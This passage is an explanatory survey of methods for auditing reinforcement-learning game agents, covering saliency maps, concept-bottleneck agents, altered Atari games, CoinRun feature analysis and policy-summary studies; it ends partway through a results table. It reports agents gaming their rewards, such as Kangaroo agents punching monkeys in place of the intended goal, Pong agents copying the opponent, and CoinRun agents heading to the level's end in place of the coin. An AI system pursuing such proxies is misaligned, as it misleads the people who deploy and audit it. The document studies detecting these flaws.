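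Atrey and colleagues advise using saliency maps for exploration and getting explanations from experiments. This is reasonable for an auditor but can be hard to do. Toybox let the experimenters move an enemy at will, and many systems offer no equivalent. The paper suggests that editing the pixels can sometimes replace this kind of intervention, and that checking for a correlation may be enough to rule out a hypothesis, as it largely was for the object maps of Amidar's enemies.

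### Testing the maps against the network

Huber and colleagues point out a gap in this method. When a hypothesis fails, the map may have misrepresented the network, or the person may have misread an accurate map, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Their own benchmark leaves human readers out of the test. It covers the blur maps, SARFA and three methods that come from image classification:

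- Occlusion slides a patch of one colour, such as black, across the image and records how far the value of the chosen action falls.
- RISE hides random parts of the image many times over and credits the pixels that were visible when the value was high.
- LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides various combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the network's output from the patches left visible.

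The test described earlier, in which randomising the output layer's weights changed the blur maps too little, is a kind of sanity check. Most of the other methods passed. LIME did less well on one of the three similarity measures, which compares edges. Its maps kept the same edges after randomisation because the outlines of the patches come from the image rather than from what the network has learned. A sharp outline on a LIME map is therefore no sign of precision. Passing a sanity check shows that a map depends on the learned weights, but not that it marks the right places.

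For a stricter test, Huber and colleagues covered the entire image and then uncovered it 84 pixels (about 1.2%) at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest. If those pixels matter most, the network's output for the chosen action should recover quickly. They plotted the output at each step and scored the map by the area under the curve. They ran the test with black or random noise as the cover, and measured either the Q-value or the advantage of the chosen action. The baseline was maps of random numbers.

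No method did well in every test. In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion maps scored 3.08 for the Q-value with black as the cover, compared with 0.53 for random maps, but they scored 0.54 with noise as the cover, compared with 0.85 for random maps. Huber and colleagues had made these occlusion maps by hiding regions in black. When they used grey instead, the score under noise rose to 2.98 and the score under black fell to about the level of the random maps. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method in the main comparison for the advantage under noise.

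The blur maps were also sensitive to the choice of cover, so a map describes how the network responds to one kind of damage to its input. The test has the same weakness as the maps, because a half-uncovered screen is also an image the game never produces. The occlusion score of 3.08 is an average with a standard deviation of 3.2, so an auditor looking at a single frame cannot count on average performance.

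The choice of method also affects which faults an auditor could find. SARFA was generally the best at capturing the advantage when black was used to cover parts of the image, and occlusion was often better for the Q-value. Huber and colleagues found no SARFA map that highlighted the displayed score. The other methods regularly highlighted it, since the score is a good indicator of how much reward is still to come. An auditor who used only SARFA on the Amidar agent might never have suspected that the agent was using the score.

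### A console whose workings are fully known

All of these tests lack an independent record of what the network computes. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, approached this problem by building a complex system whose workings are fully known. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software in two programming languages. Both versions matched a reference emulator on 64 games, in every byte of working memory and every pixel on the screen.

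The idea came from a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor from the family used in the Atari console. The methods revealed structure that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised. Jonas and Kording could be confident of this because engineers already knew the chip's design.

Gradient-based saliency needs a system in which small changes to the input cause small changes to the output, and a processor consists of abrupt choices. Maier and colleagues rewrote each choice in a form that has a gradient. To read memory, for example, the console multiplies the memory contents by a list that has a 1 at the requested address and 0 everywhere else. If the memory holds (5, 9, 2) and the program asks for the middle value, the result is

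(0, 1, 0) · (5, 9, 2) = 9

The gradient with respect to the memory is (0, 1, 0), which correctly identifies the one byte that mattered. Where the program either jumps to another instruction or continues, a smooth curve replaces the switch only for calculating the gradient. The game still runs on the exact values.

In a demonstration with Space Invaders, Maier and colleagues asked how the joystick affects the screen. The ordinary gradient was zero everywhere because the cannon's position was a whole number, which blocks gradients. A saliency map based on that gradient would have shown the joystick having no effect. After they replaced the whole-number position with a smooth approximation, the entire gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. The reverse calculation, from the cannon's movement back to the joystick, gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which matches how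 the controls work.

Here a saliency method produced a demonstrably false answer, which the researchers could correct because they knew how the program worked. Nobody has that knowledge of a learned policy. Maier and colleagues state that they have not yet built a benchmark, ranked any methods or studied a learned agent. Even a complete benchmark would test saliency methods on a hand-written program. Failure there would be a reason to distrust a method, but success would not guarantee a correct account of a neural network, which may organise its computations quite differently.

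### Training the map to be faithful

One answer to these criticisms is to make fidelity the goal from the start. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a second network, VisionMask, to draw the maps for an existing agent. For each action a it produces a mask m, with values from 0 (hide the pixel) to 1 (keep it), and the agent then sees

s′ = s ⊙ m + b ⊙ (1 − m)

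where s is the original image and b is the game's background. Training rewards VisionMask when the masked image leads the agent to its original action and the masks for other actions do not. The inverse image, which shows only what the mask hid, should leave the agent with no preference among its actions. A penalty on the mask's area is also necessary, because a mask that kept the whole image would reproduce the agent's choice perfectly and explain nothing.

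Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask's masks in six environments and found that the agent chose the same action from the masked image as from the full one in 87.8% to 99.6% of states. When they used the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues as masks, the range was 16.9% to 92.7%. This comparison favors VisionMask, because it was trained to produce almost exactly this result and blur maps were not designed to be used as masks. An earlier method that also learns its masks did much better than the blur maps, at 84.2% to 97.6%.

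A high score may also fail to explain the agent's choice, because VisionMask only has to find a partial image that triggers the right action. The agent may never have seen such an image in training, so it could be responding to something different from what it responded to on the full screen. Zuo and colleagues offer some evidence against this by removing highlighted objects from otherwise complete scenes. When they erased a shark in Seaquest, the agent stopped firing, and when they erased a plant in Super Mario Bros., it jumped right instead of moving left. But these are illustrations, and the researchers did not report how often such removals changed the agent's action.

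They also showed 63 people nine decisions, each with its saliency map, and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent. More than 89% said yes. The study had no correct answers to check responses against and no comparison group without maps, so it cannot show whether the maps improved understanding.

### Adding up saliency over a whole training run

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the criticisms by Atrey and colleagues as a set of requirements. They replaced the interpretation of individual frames with a statistic. It uses relevance propagation, a method that starts from the network's output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every input pixel has a portion. Leaving aside a weighting by neurons, the profile of an object o is

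h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₚ Rₚ(x)

where Rₚ(x) is the relevance of pixel p in image x, the inner sum covers the pixels that belong to the object, and the outer sum covers a fixed set of N = 50 images. If the bricks account for 70% of the relevance in one image and 50% in another, their average over the two is 60%. Because the images stay the same throughout training, any change in the profile must come from the network.

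In Breakout they followed ten agents for each of four learning algorithms. Early in training, all four kinds of agent shifted relevance from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle. Later they diverged. Bricks took up about 60% of the relevance in deep Q-networks and in a variant called QR-DQN, but only about 20% in A2C and in PPO, another common algorithm. The profiles suggested that the first pair would suffer if the bricks changed, so Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and measured

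Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before

For the deep Q-networks and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1 during training, meaning they lost nearly all their reward. For A2C and PPO, it stayed near 0. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any algorithm. In the unaltered game, QR-DQN had reached about the same score as A2C and PPO, roughly 400, so an auditor comparing scores would not have foreseen QR-DQN's loss. The broad pattern, including the heavy reliance on bricks, also appeared with three other saliency methods.

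Beylier and colleagues came closer to detecting an unacceptable strategy in another experiment, in which they added a second ball to Pong that earned nothing. The agents still gave it a noticeable share of the relevance. In 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both, agents mostly went for the one with the larger share. Those trained with the worthless ball still chose it some of the time. Swapping the balls' colours made no difference, so the preference was not a response to colour. Footage might also have revealed this habit, and the study had no human participants with whom to compare footage and saliency maps.

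In a third case, agents controlled a simulated human arm and had to press the correct one of four buttons. The agents relied mainly on sensing the arm's position, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that they had memorised where the buttons were. When new agents were trained with buttons that moved, the buttons received significantly more relevance. This is weaker evidence than the recoloured bricks, because it compares agents with different training and does not show that the original agents would miss a button that had moved. The new agents also performed far worse, scoring −4.5 on average against the original agents' 76.4.

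These experiments make a good case for using saliency to generate predictions and then testing them, as Atrey and colleagues wanted researchers to do. Like the object maps, the method can score only objects listed in advance. Beylier and colleagues add that it may obscure relations such as distance and speed, which an auditor would need to check for tailgating.

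## Flaws that nobody planted in Pong and CoinRun agents

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report a flaw in Pong agents, which rely on the opponent's paddle to decide where to put their own. The agents still win because the opponent follows the ball, so copying the opponent usually puts them in the right place. On video, such an agent looks much like one that tracks the ball.

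### An agent built from named objects

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the habit in a type of agent they had designed to be readable, the SCoBot (Successive Concept Bottleneck agent). A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that passes on only quantities people have named in advance. A SCoBot has two of them:

image → objects and their properties → relations between objects → action

The first stage lists the objects on the screen with their type, position, previous position, size and colour. In these experiments the list came from the console's memory, so it was almost free of errors. The second stage applies fixed formulas to the list to calculate values such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learned by trial and error to choose actions from these values, and the researchers then distilled it into a decision tree.

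In a skiing game, one path through the tree led to a right turn because the horizontal distance to the left-hand flag was above 15 pixels, which is a sensible reason. In Pong, the path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely left out the ball.

This oddity led Delfosse and colleagues to examine how the opponent moves. They found that the game moves the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. They recorded both heights at every tenth frame over 100,000 frames of random play, and the correlation was 0.996. They think the paddle is the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen, but they did not test this.

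### Hiding the opponent and holding it still

The tree described only the SCoBot, so Delfosse and colleagues tested whether ordinary image-based agents had the same habit. They made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play.

Saliency maps had not revealed the flaw. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected if a player tracks the ball to catch it and the opponent to aim past it. Greydanus and colleagues had also read their Pong maps as showing a deliberate winning shot. Delfosse and colleagues say their result casts doubt on the faithfulness of such maps. That seems too harsh, since the maps marked the opponent and the agents did depend on it. But the maps could not show that the agents needed the opponent to catch the ball at all.

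An agent may fail against an invisible opponent simply because its network has never met a screen with one paddle. A second version of the game keeps everything visible but holds the opponent still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. This should hardly affect an agent that tracks the ball. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports scores as points won minus points lost in a game to 21. Agents trained with the PPO algorithm fell from 16.0 in the normal game to −12.6 in the altered one, while random play scored −20.1. Agents trained on the altered game reached 18.1 in it, so the change had not made Pong harder to learn. A handful of human players were far worse than the agents at normal Pong, but the motionless opponent did not lower their scores, which were −13.7 in the normal game and −12.2 in the altered one.

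The agents still did better than random play, so they may have made some use of the ball. The test shows that they could not catch it reliably without the opponent's movements as a guide.

### Taking the opponent out of the input

To correct the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from its list of objects and trained it again. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and the old one 17.2, so an auditor could not tell from the scores which had the flaw. The new agent could also play against an invisible opponent, but this was guaranteed because the opponent was no longer part of its input. The experiment does show that an agent can learn to win without information about the opponent, though such an agent cannot aim away from it.

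The developer of an image-based agent can't delete an object from a list, but could change the training game or the reward instead. When Delfosse and colleagues gave a SCoBot extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, they observed that it no longer relied on the opponent. But such repairs can introduce new faults. When they rewarded closeness to the flags in the skiing game, the agent learned to stop between them, and they had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

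They also found a fault that anyone watching the footage could see without an explanation method. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more, so agents learned to stay there and punch.

### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the Pong test to 32 variations of 17 Atari games. Most were meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The researchers measured the change in performance as

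[(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M and M′ are the agent's scores in the original and altered games, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. In Pong with the motionless opponent, a deep Q-network (DQN) fell from 19 to −15. If random play scores −20 in both versions, the change is (5 − 39) / 39, or about −87%.

These are some of the raw scores for three of the six kinds of image-based agent:

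| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

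The Pong result held for five of the six kinds of agent. The exception was IMPALA, which combines a more complex network with a different training method, and nobody has established which of these explains the exception. Even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played in the study. SCoBots lost less than 30% in 9 of those 15 games.

About 130 people each practised one game, played it for a further 15 minutes, and then played its altered version for 15 minutes. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. This supports the claim that most of the changes were simplifications, but the comparison with the agents somewhat favours the humans, because they always played the altered version last, after the most practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents could not.

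A drop in score is also harder to interpret than Blüml and colleagues suggest when they take it as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts. Their interpretation is convincing for Pong, because agents trained on the altered game mastered it. In Kangaroo without monkeys, however, PPO agents scored 0 in the *HackAtari* experiments even when they had trained on that version. Removing the monkeys makes the game easier for someone who knows where to climb, but it also removes the points that a trial-and-error learner finds first. In the altered Bank Heist, police cars chase the player constantly and every image-based agent scored 0, perhaps only because the game had become harder.

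The red-brick results show that findings from one set of agents may not hold for another. The DQN agents trained by Beylier and colleagues lost nearly all their reward when the bricks changed colour, whereas the DQN agents here did slightly better with red bricks. An auditor therefore has to run such a test on the agent under review.

### Reading a network that plays CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for faults inside the network of an agent that plays CoinRun, a game that generates a new level each time. The agent has to get past enemies, spinning buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the far end, which is the only reward. The network receives one small image at a time and has no memory. Besides choosing actions, it outputs a value V, roughly the probability of completing the level, discounted for the time still needed.

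Hilton and colleagues first divided V among the activations of a hidden layer, using a method called integrated gradients:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here A(x) is the layer's activations for image x, and F is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into V. The integral averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual levels. The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between V and its baseline. Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, and V = 0.5 + 0.2a₁ − 0.3a₂. Then V is 0.6, and the attributions are +0.4 and −0.3, which add up to 0.1, the amount by which V exceeds its baseline of 0.5.

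The layer has 32 channels at every position, too many to follow by eye. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce them to a few features, each a weighted mix of channels. They looked at the image patches that activated each feature most strongly and gave the features names such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". They could then play back a run with coloured marks over the objects that raised or lowered V.

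The agent failed about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues analyzed three example failures. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air, and the agent drifted right and hit the saw when it reappeared. In another, the platform where the agent was going to land dropped out of view, and the agent fell short. In the third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Hilton and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to the agent's lack of memory, often combined with an unlucky random choice of action.

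The network also misidentified some objects, but this did not cause the failures. The researchers found these errors by searching for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than V had implied. At one point, V rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, V fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Each error lasted a single time step and did not affect the agent's actions.

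### Deleting the buzzsaw feature

If the feature named "buzzsaw obstacle" really carries information about buzzsaws, an agent without it should hit more of them and otherwise play as before. Hilton and colleagues tested this by editing the weights of the next layer. They multiplied them by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where v is the feature's direction among the 32 channels and I is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged. P removes whatever part of the activations lies along v. With two channels and v = (1, 0), for example, activations of (3, 2) become (0, 2). The researchers made a second edited agent without the "enemy moving left" feature and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure:

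| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving-enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both predictions came true. Collisions with enemies moving right also increased after the second edit, probably because enemies can turn round. The last row shows that the account was incomplete. Deleting the feature raised buzzsaw failures by about 12 percentage points, while making the saws invisible raised them by about 32, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers had not identified.

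The edits confirm that two features were labeled correctly, but they do not test the explanations for the three failures. The researchers could have checked whether the hidden buzzsaw caused the first failure by replaying the same moment with the enemy moved aside, but they do not report doing so.

### A flaw in what CoinRun agents pursue

Delfosse and colleagues recount how di Langosco and colleagues found a more serious flaw in CoinRun agents. When di Langosco's group moved the coin away from its usual place at the end of the level, the agents still went to the end. The coin had always been there during training, so an agent scored the same whether it had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level.

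The result affects how an auditor should read Hilton and colleagues' overlay, which marks coins as good news, although they analysed different agents. V estimates the chance of finishing, and a coin on the screen means that the end is near. V can therefore rise when a coin appears, even if the agent isn't heading for it. Hilton and colleagues mention the related difficulty that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network can divide the credit between them in many ways that produce nearly the same V.

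Their method's results were also harder to interpret when the agent had learned less general skills. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed almost all of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of these agents' features interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could partly guess which agent they were looking at. If the pattern is real, the method is least useful for agents that generalize poorly, which are the ones that most need an audit.

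### What an outside auditor would need

In Pong, the decision tree gave reason to suspect a flaw, and altering the game proved it. The tree was not strictly necessary, because only three things move in Pong and a tester who hid or froze each in turn would have found the problem. In a game with dozens of objects, a readable rule could save a great deal of searching. It also gives a reason for the failure, which a drop in score does not. The explanation contributed more in CoinRun, since the buzzsaw feature had to be found before anyone could delete it. But making the buzzsaws invisible required no explanation, and it measured the agent's dependence on seeing them more fully than deleting the feature did.

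In both projects, the people who used the explanations had also built the tools. Neither project compared them with people who had only footage. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes the same criticism of concept bottlenecks in general, which are presented as interpretable but rarely tested with human users.

An outside auditor could run the Pong test without seeing the network's weights, given a copy of the agent and a game that can be altered. Altering the game takes some expertise, because Pong stores the opponent's position in two memory cells and immediately restores one of them if it is overwritten. The readable tree is harder to obtain. Training a SCoBot takes about eight hours on one graphics card, but it produces a new agent, whose tree may not describe the agent awaiting approval.

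The CoinRun analysis requires the weights, a few thousand sample images and enough time to study individual runs step by step. It also depended on Hilton and colleagues deciding before training to use 5 convolutional layers instead of 12, which gathered the object features into a single layer where they could find them. An auditor brought in after training has to work with whatever network the developer chose.

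## Choosing which moments of Ms. Pac-Man play to show

An auditor who cannot inspect the network or alter the game can still watch recordings of the agent. Recordings of many games may last for hours, and much of that time may be uninformative, such as when Ms. Pac-Man eats dots in an empty corridor. A policy summary cuts them down to a few short clips. Language models can also write summaries as text, but the methods researchers developed between 2018 and 2021 select clips or single states.

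Each clip is a recording, so unlike a surrogate, it cannot misrepresent what the agent did. A summary can still mislead by leaving things out, so the rule for choosing clips is the most important part of the method.

### Scoring a state by what is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing the states in which the choice of action makes the most difference to the agent's future reward. They gave each state an importance score, the highest action value minus the lowest:

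I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The score is high when a ghost is next to Ms. Pac-Man, because moving away may be worth far more than moving towards it. It is low in an empty corridor, where turning round delays her only a moment. Calculating the score requires the agent's action values at each step but not the weights of its network.

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm chooses clips while the agent plays. In the experiments it ran 50 games and kept five clips, each 40 states long, by the following procedure:

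1. Calculate I(s) for the current state.
2. Add the state to the summary if there are fewer than five clips, or if its score beats the lowest score in the summary. In the second case, drop the lowest-scoring clip.
3. Ten steps later, save the clip. It contains the 29 states before the important one, the important state itself and the 10 after it.
4. Consider no other state until 50 steps have passed, so that clips do not overlap.

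Because of this waiting period, the summary does not always contain the five highest-scoring states. Suppose a state with a score of 20 enters the summary and a state with a score of 30 follows 15 steps later. The algorithm skips the second state, and the first state's clip ends before reaching it.

The highest-scoring moments may also look alike, so the viewer may see five similar escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state scores higher. Suppose the summary contains an escape scoring 30 and a power pellet scoring 12, and the agent makes another escape scoring 25. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the pellet with the new escape, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the two escapes and keep both the first escape and the pellet.

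### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and picked the agent they would want to play for them. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Each person compared all three pairs of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, clips from random points in play, and the first clips of play.

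People's odds of choosing correctly were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12.09 times as high as with the first clips. If people were right 60% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they were right 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. The first clips were particularly misleading in what should have been the easiest comparison, between the 200-game and 2,000-game agents. Amir and Amir suspect this was because the best agent took more risks early in the game. An auditor who watches only the first few minutes could be misled in the same way.

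A second experiment, with 48 new participants, replaced the first clips with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The odds ratio relative to random clips was 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The two algorithms differed significantly only on the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, where HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had an odds ratio of 4.2 over HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often justified their choice on that pair by saying that a ghost caught the 200-game agent in its HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary. A single clip may therefore explain much of the difference, and another run of the algorithm might not have selected it.

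People in the second experiment made better choices with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir saw a similar mismatch in the first experiment, and they suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it omits.

In both experiments, the correct answer was the agent with the higher score, and the agents differed only in how long they had trained. The results show that the summaries helped people recognise skill. An agent with an unacceptable strategy may also be highly skilled, in which case its summary would show that skill.

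### What the importance score cannot see

A delivery robot might have a reward that covers speed and damage to the robot but not damage to gardens. At the top of a flight of steps, turning left has an action value of 10, turning right 9, and driving forward −20. The importance score is 10 − (−20) = 30. Later the robot reaches a flower bed. Driving across it has a value of 5.0. Going round it takes slightly longer and has a value of 4.9 on one side and 4.8 on the other, so the score is 5.0 − 4.8 = 0.2.

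The robot drives across the flower bed, and the summary leaves this out because many other moments score higher. The owner would object strongly to the damage, but the score is based on the agent's own values, which don't account for flowers. Adding a term for gardens to the reward would raise the moment's score, but it would also give the robot a reason to avoid the flower bed.

Random clips could do better here. If one random clip in five shows the robot crossing a flower bed, a summary of five independent clips has a 67% chance of including at least one crossing. HIGHLIGHTS would include one only if it happened shortly before or after a high-scoring state. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV is slightly more likely to include one, because a flower-bed state added while the summary is still filling up stays until a similar state with a higher score replaces it.

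Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states people consider important, and they suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. That could help when one agent has learned badly. But if all the agents had trained with the same reward, they would all have learned to ignore the flower bed, and their combined scores would not reveal it.

### Would viewers notice the gap?

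A viewer who knows the task might notice that the flower bed is missing and ask about it. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, rely on viewers in this way. They define a critical state as one in which the best action is much better than the average action:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/n) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

Here n is the number of actions and t is a threshold. The robot's state at the steps scores 10 − (−0.33) = 10.33, and its state at the flower bed scores 5.0 − 4.9 = 0.1, so this measure has the same blind spot. Another definition counts a state as critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This works only if training encourages the agent to act randomly where the choice matters little, because an ordinary policy may prefer a few actions just as strongly in every state.

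Huang and colleagues want users to compare the robot's critical states with the states they would consider critical. If an expected state is missing, a user can refuse to deploy the robot or be ready to take control in that situation.

They tested this with 72 people and the game of Pong. Some participants saw a set of two critical states in which the agent acted correctly. Others saw a set with one of these states missing, which implied that the agent would probably miss balls coming from above. The omission did not significantly reduce their stated trust. People who saw sets with missing or unnecessary states may have been readier to take control, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). With an average of 12 people in each of the six conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. By contrast, participants who saw the agent choose a wrong action in a critical state trusted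 it much less (p < 0.0001).

In a second study, 60 people judged two simulated driving agents, one trained for longer than the other. For each agent, Huang and colleagues took the most critical 10% of 10,000 time steps, sorted them into ten groups of similar states and showed some participants the most critical state from each group. Other participants saw either random states or one minute of continuous footage. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001), which is evidence that a good selection can be more useful than a short piece of continuous footage. However, they were also less inclined than the other participants to take control from either agent. Auditors should be wary of this effect, because a method that helps people compare agents may also raise their trust in both.

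### Rare, uncertain and unfavourable moments

A summary can also draw on several measures at once. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the agent's history for four kinds of information:

- how often it visited each state, which gives frequent and infrequent situations;
- how evenly it spread its choices over the available actions, which gives certain and uncertain ones;
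- whether a state's value is at least as high, or at least as low, as the values of all the states that can follow it, which gives local maxima and minima;
- the most likely sequence of actions from a local minimum to a local maximum, which shows the agent getting out of difficulty.

The second measure is the normalised entropy

ξ = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

where p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent took action a and N is the number of actions. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 if it takes all of them equally often. At the flower bed, a robot that chose almost at random would score close to 1, and the state could appear among the uncertain ones, although it would compete with every other state in which the choice hardly matters. A robot that always took the highest-valued action would score 0.

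Visit counts do not depend on the agent's values. A frequency-based summary may show the robot crossing flower beds if it does so very often or hardly ever, but could miss a habit that is neither common nor rare.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested these measures on Frogger, in which the player guides frogs across a road and then across a river on floating logs. One of their three agents had well-tuned settings, and the other two had deliberate flaws. The "high-vision" agent detected cars from too far away, and the "fear-water" agent received a penalty of 10,000 for drowning instead of the usual 200. In 2,000 test games, the fear-water agent never drowned and never got past the first level. It lost 3,604 lives to cars and 2,396 to the time limit.

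In an online study, people watched summaries based on different measures and judged the agents' abilities. Summaries that showed only good or only bad moments could create false expectations. Showing both frequent and infrequent situations gave people a correct idea of an agent's general ability, and showing short sequences from a minimum to a maximum gave them an accurate picture of its strategy. Auditors therefore have reason not to rely on one measure, especially when they don't know what kind of fault to expect.

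The fear-water agent also shows that the importance score can help reveal some badly designed rewards. Its excessive penalty of 10,000 should create a huge gap between the action values at the edge of the river, so HIGHLIGHTS would probably show the agent refusing to cross. There would be no such gap if the flaw were a missing penalty.

### Fitting the summary to the viewer

Viewers have to generalise from the clips to situations they have not seen. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, turned this into an optimisation problem. They chose a set T of k examples, each a state with the agent's action, to maximise

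ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

where π* is the agent's policy, M is a model of how people generalise, π̂ is the policy that M reconstructs from the examples, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

The study tested two models of how a viewer generalises from examples. In imitation learning, the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in the most similar example. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer works out what reward would explain the examples, then predicts actions that would earn it. In computer simulations, reconstruction of the agent's policy was usually best when the same model selected the examples and generalised from them.

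The researchers then asked 147 people to predict nine actions of an agent after studying a summary. One task used a simulator of HIV treatment, with disguised names and bar charts of six blood measurements. The other used a grid of coloured squares, some of which the agent preferred.

| Task | Imitation-based summary | Reward-based summary | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
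| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described a method like imitation, which fits their better results with the imitation-based summary. In the grid task, 27% described inferring the agent's goals and 15% described imitation. Those who inferred goals were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who imitated, whichever summary they saw. In that task, how people reasoned therefore mattered much more than which examples they saw.

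Lage and colleagues' approach has different blind spots because it does not rank states by the gap between action values. A reward-based summary might well include the flower bed, because crossing it to save a second implies that the penalty for crossing is worth no more than a second, which viewers could not infer from the clips of the steps. But the inference works only if whoever builds the summary has listed flower beds among the features that a reward could depend on. The imitation version tries to minimise the number of wrong predictions and weights them all equally, so if flower beds make up 1% of states, a summary that ignores them could still support 99% accuracy.

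### Better clips or saliency maps?

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether adding saliency maps to well-chosen clips benefits people. Huber and co-author André had also worked on the benchmark of saliency methods described earlier.

The study used deep Q-networks that played the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. The "regular" agent learned from the normal game score. The "power pill" agent received reward only for eating power pellets, and the "fear-ghosts" agent received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it. Because the researchers knew what each agent had been trained to achieve, they had a partial answer key.

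The importance score had to change because this version of the game has nine joystick actions, some of which do the same thing in many states. The agents also rarely tried some actions, whose values could be arbitrarily low. The new score is the highest action value minus the second highest. This lowers the delivery robot's score at the steps from 30 to 1, because turning left and turning right are almost equally good. The flower bed scores 0.1 and remains unimportant.

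Huber and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of play for each agent, then ranked the states and left out any that looked too similar to those already chosen. Each summary had five clips. They made the saliency maps with a form of relevance propagation that follows only the strongest contributions through the network's convolutional layers, and overlaid them on the video in green.

The 133 participants each saw one of four kinds of summary, with 33 or 34 people per group. They first studied each agent separately, described its strategy in writing and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. The researchers had decided beforehand how many points each object would gain or lose. Participants then compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play for them. After excluding people who had not watched enough of the videos, Huber and colleagues obtained these averages:

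| Summary | Points for choosing objects | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
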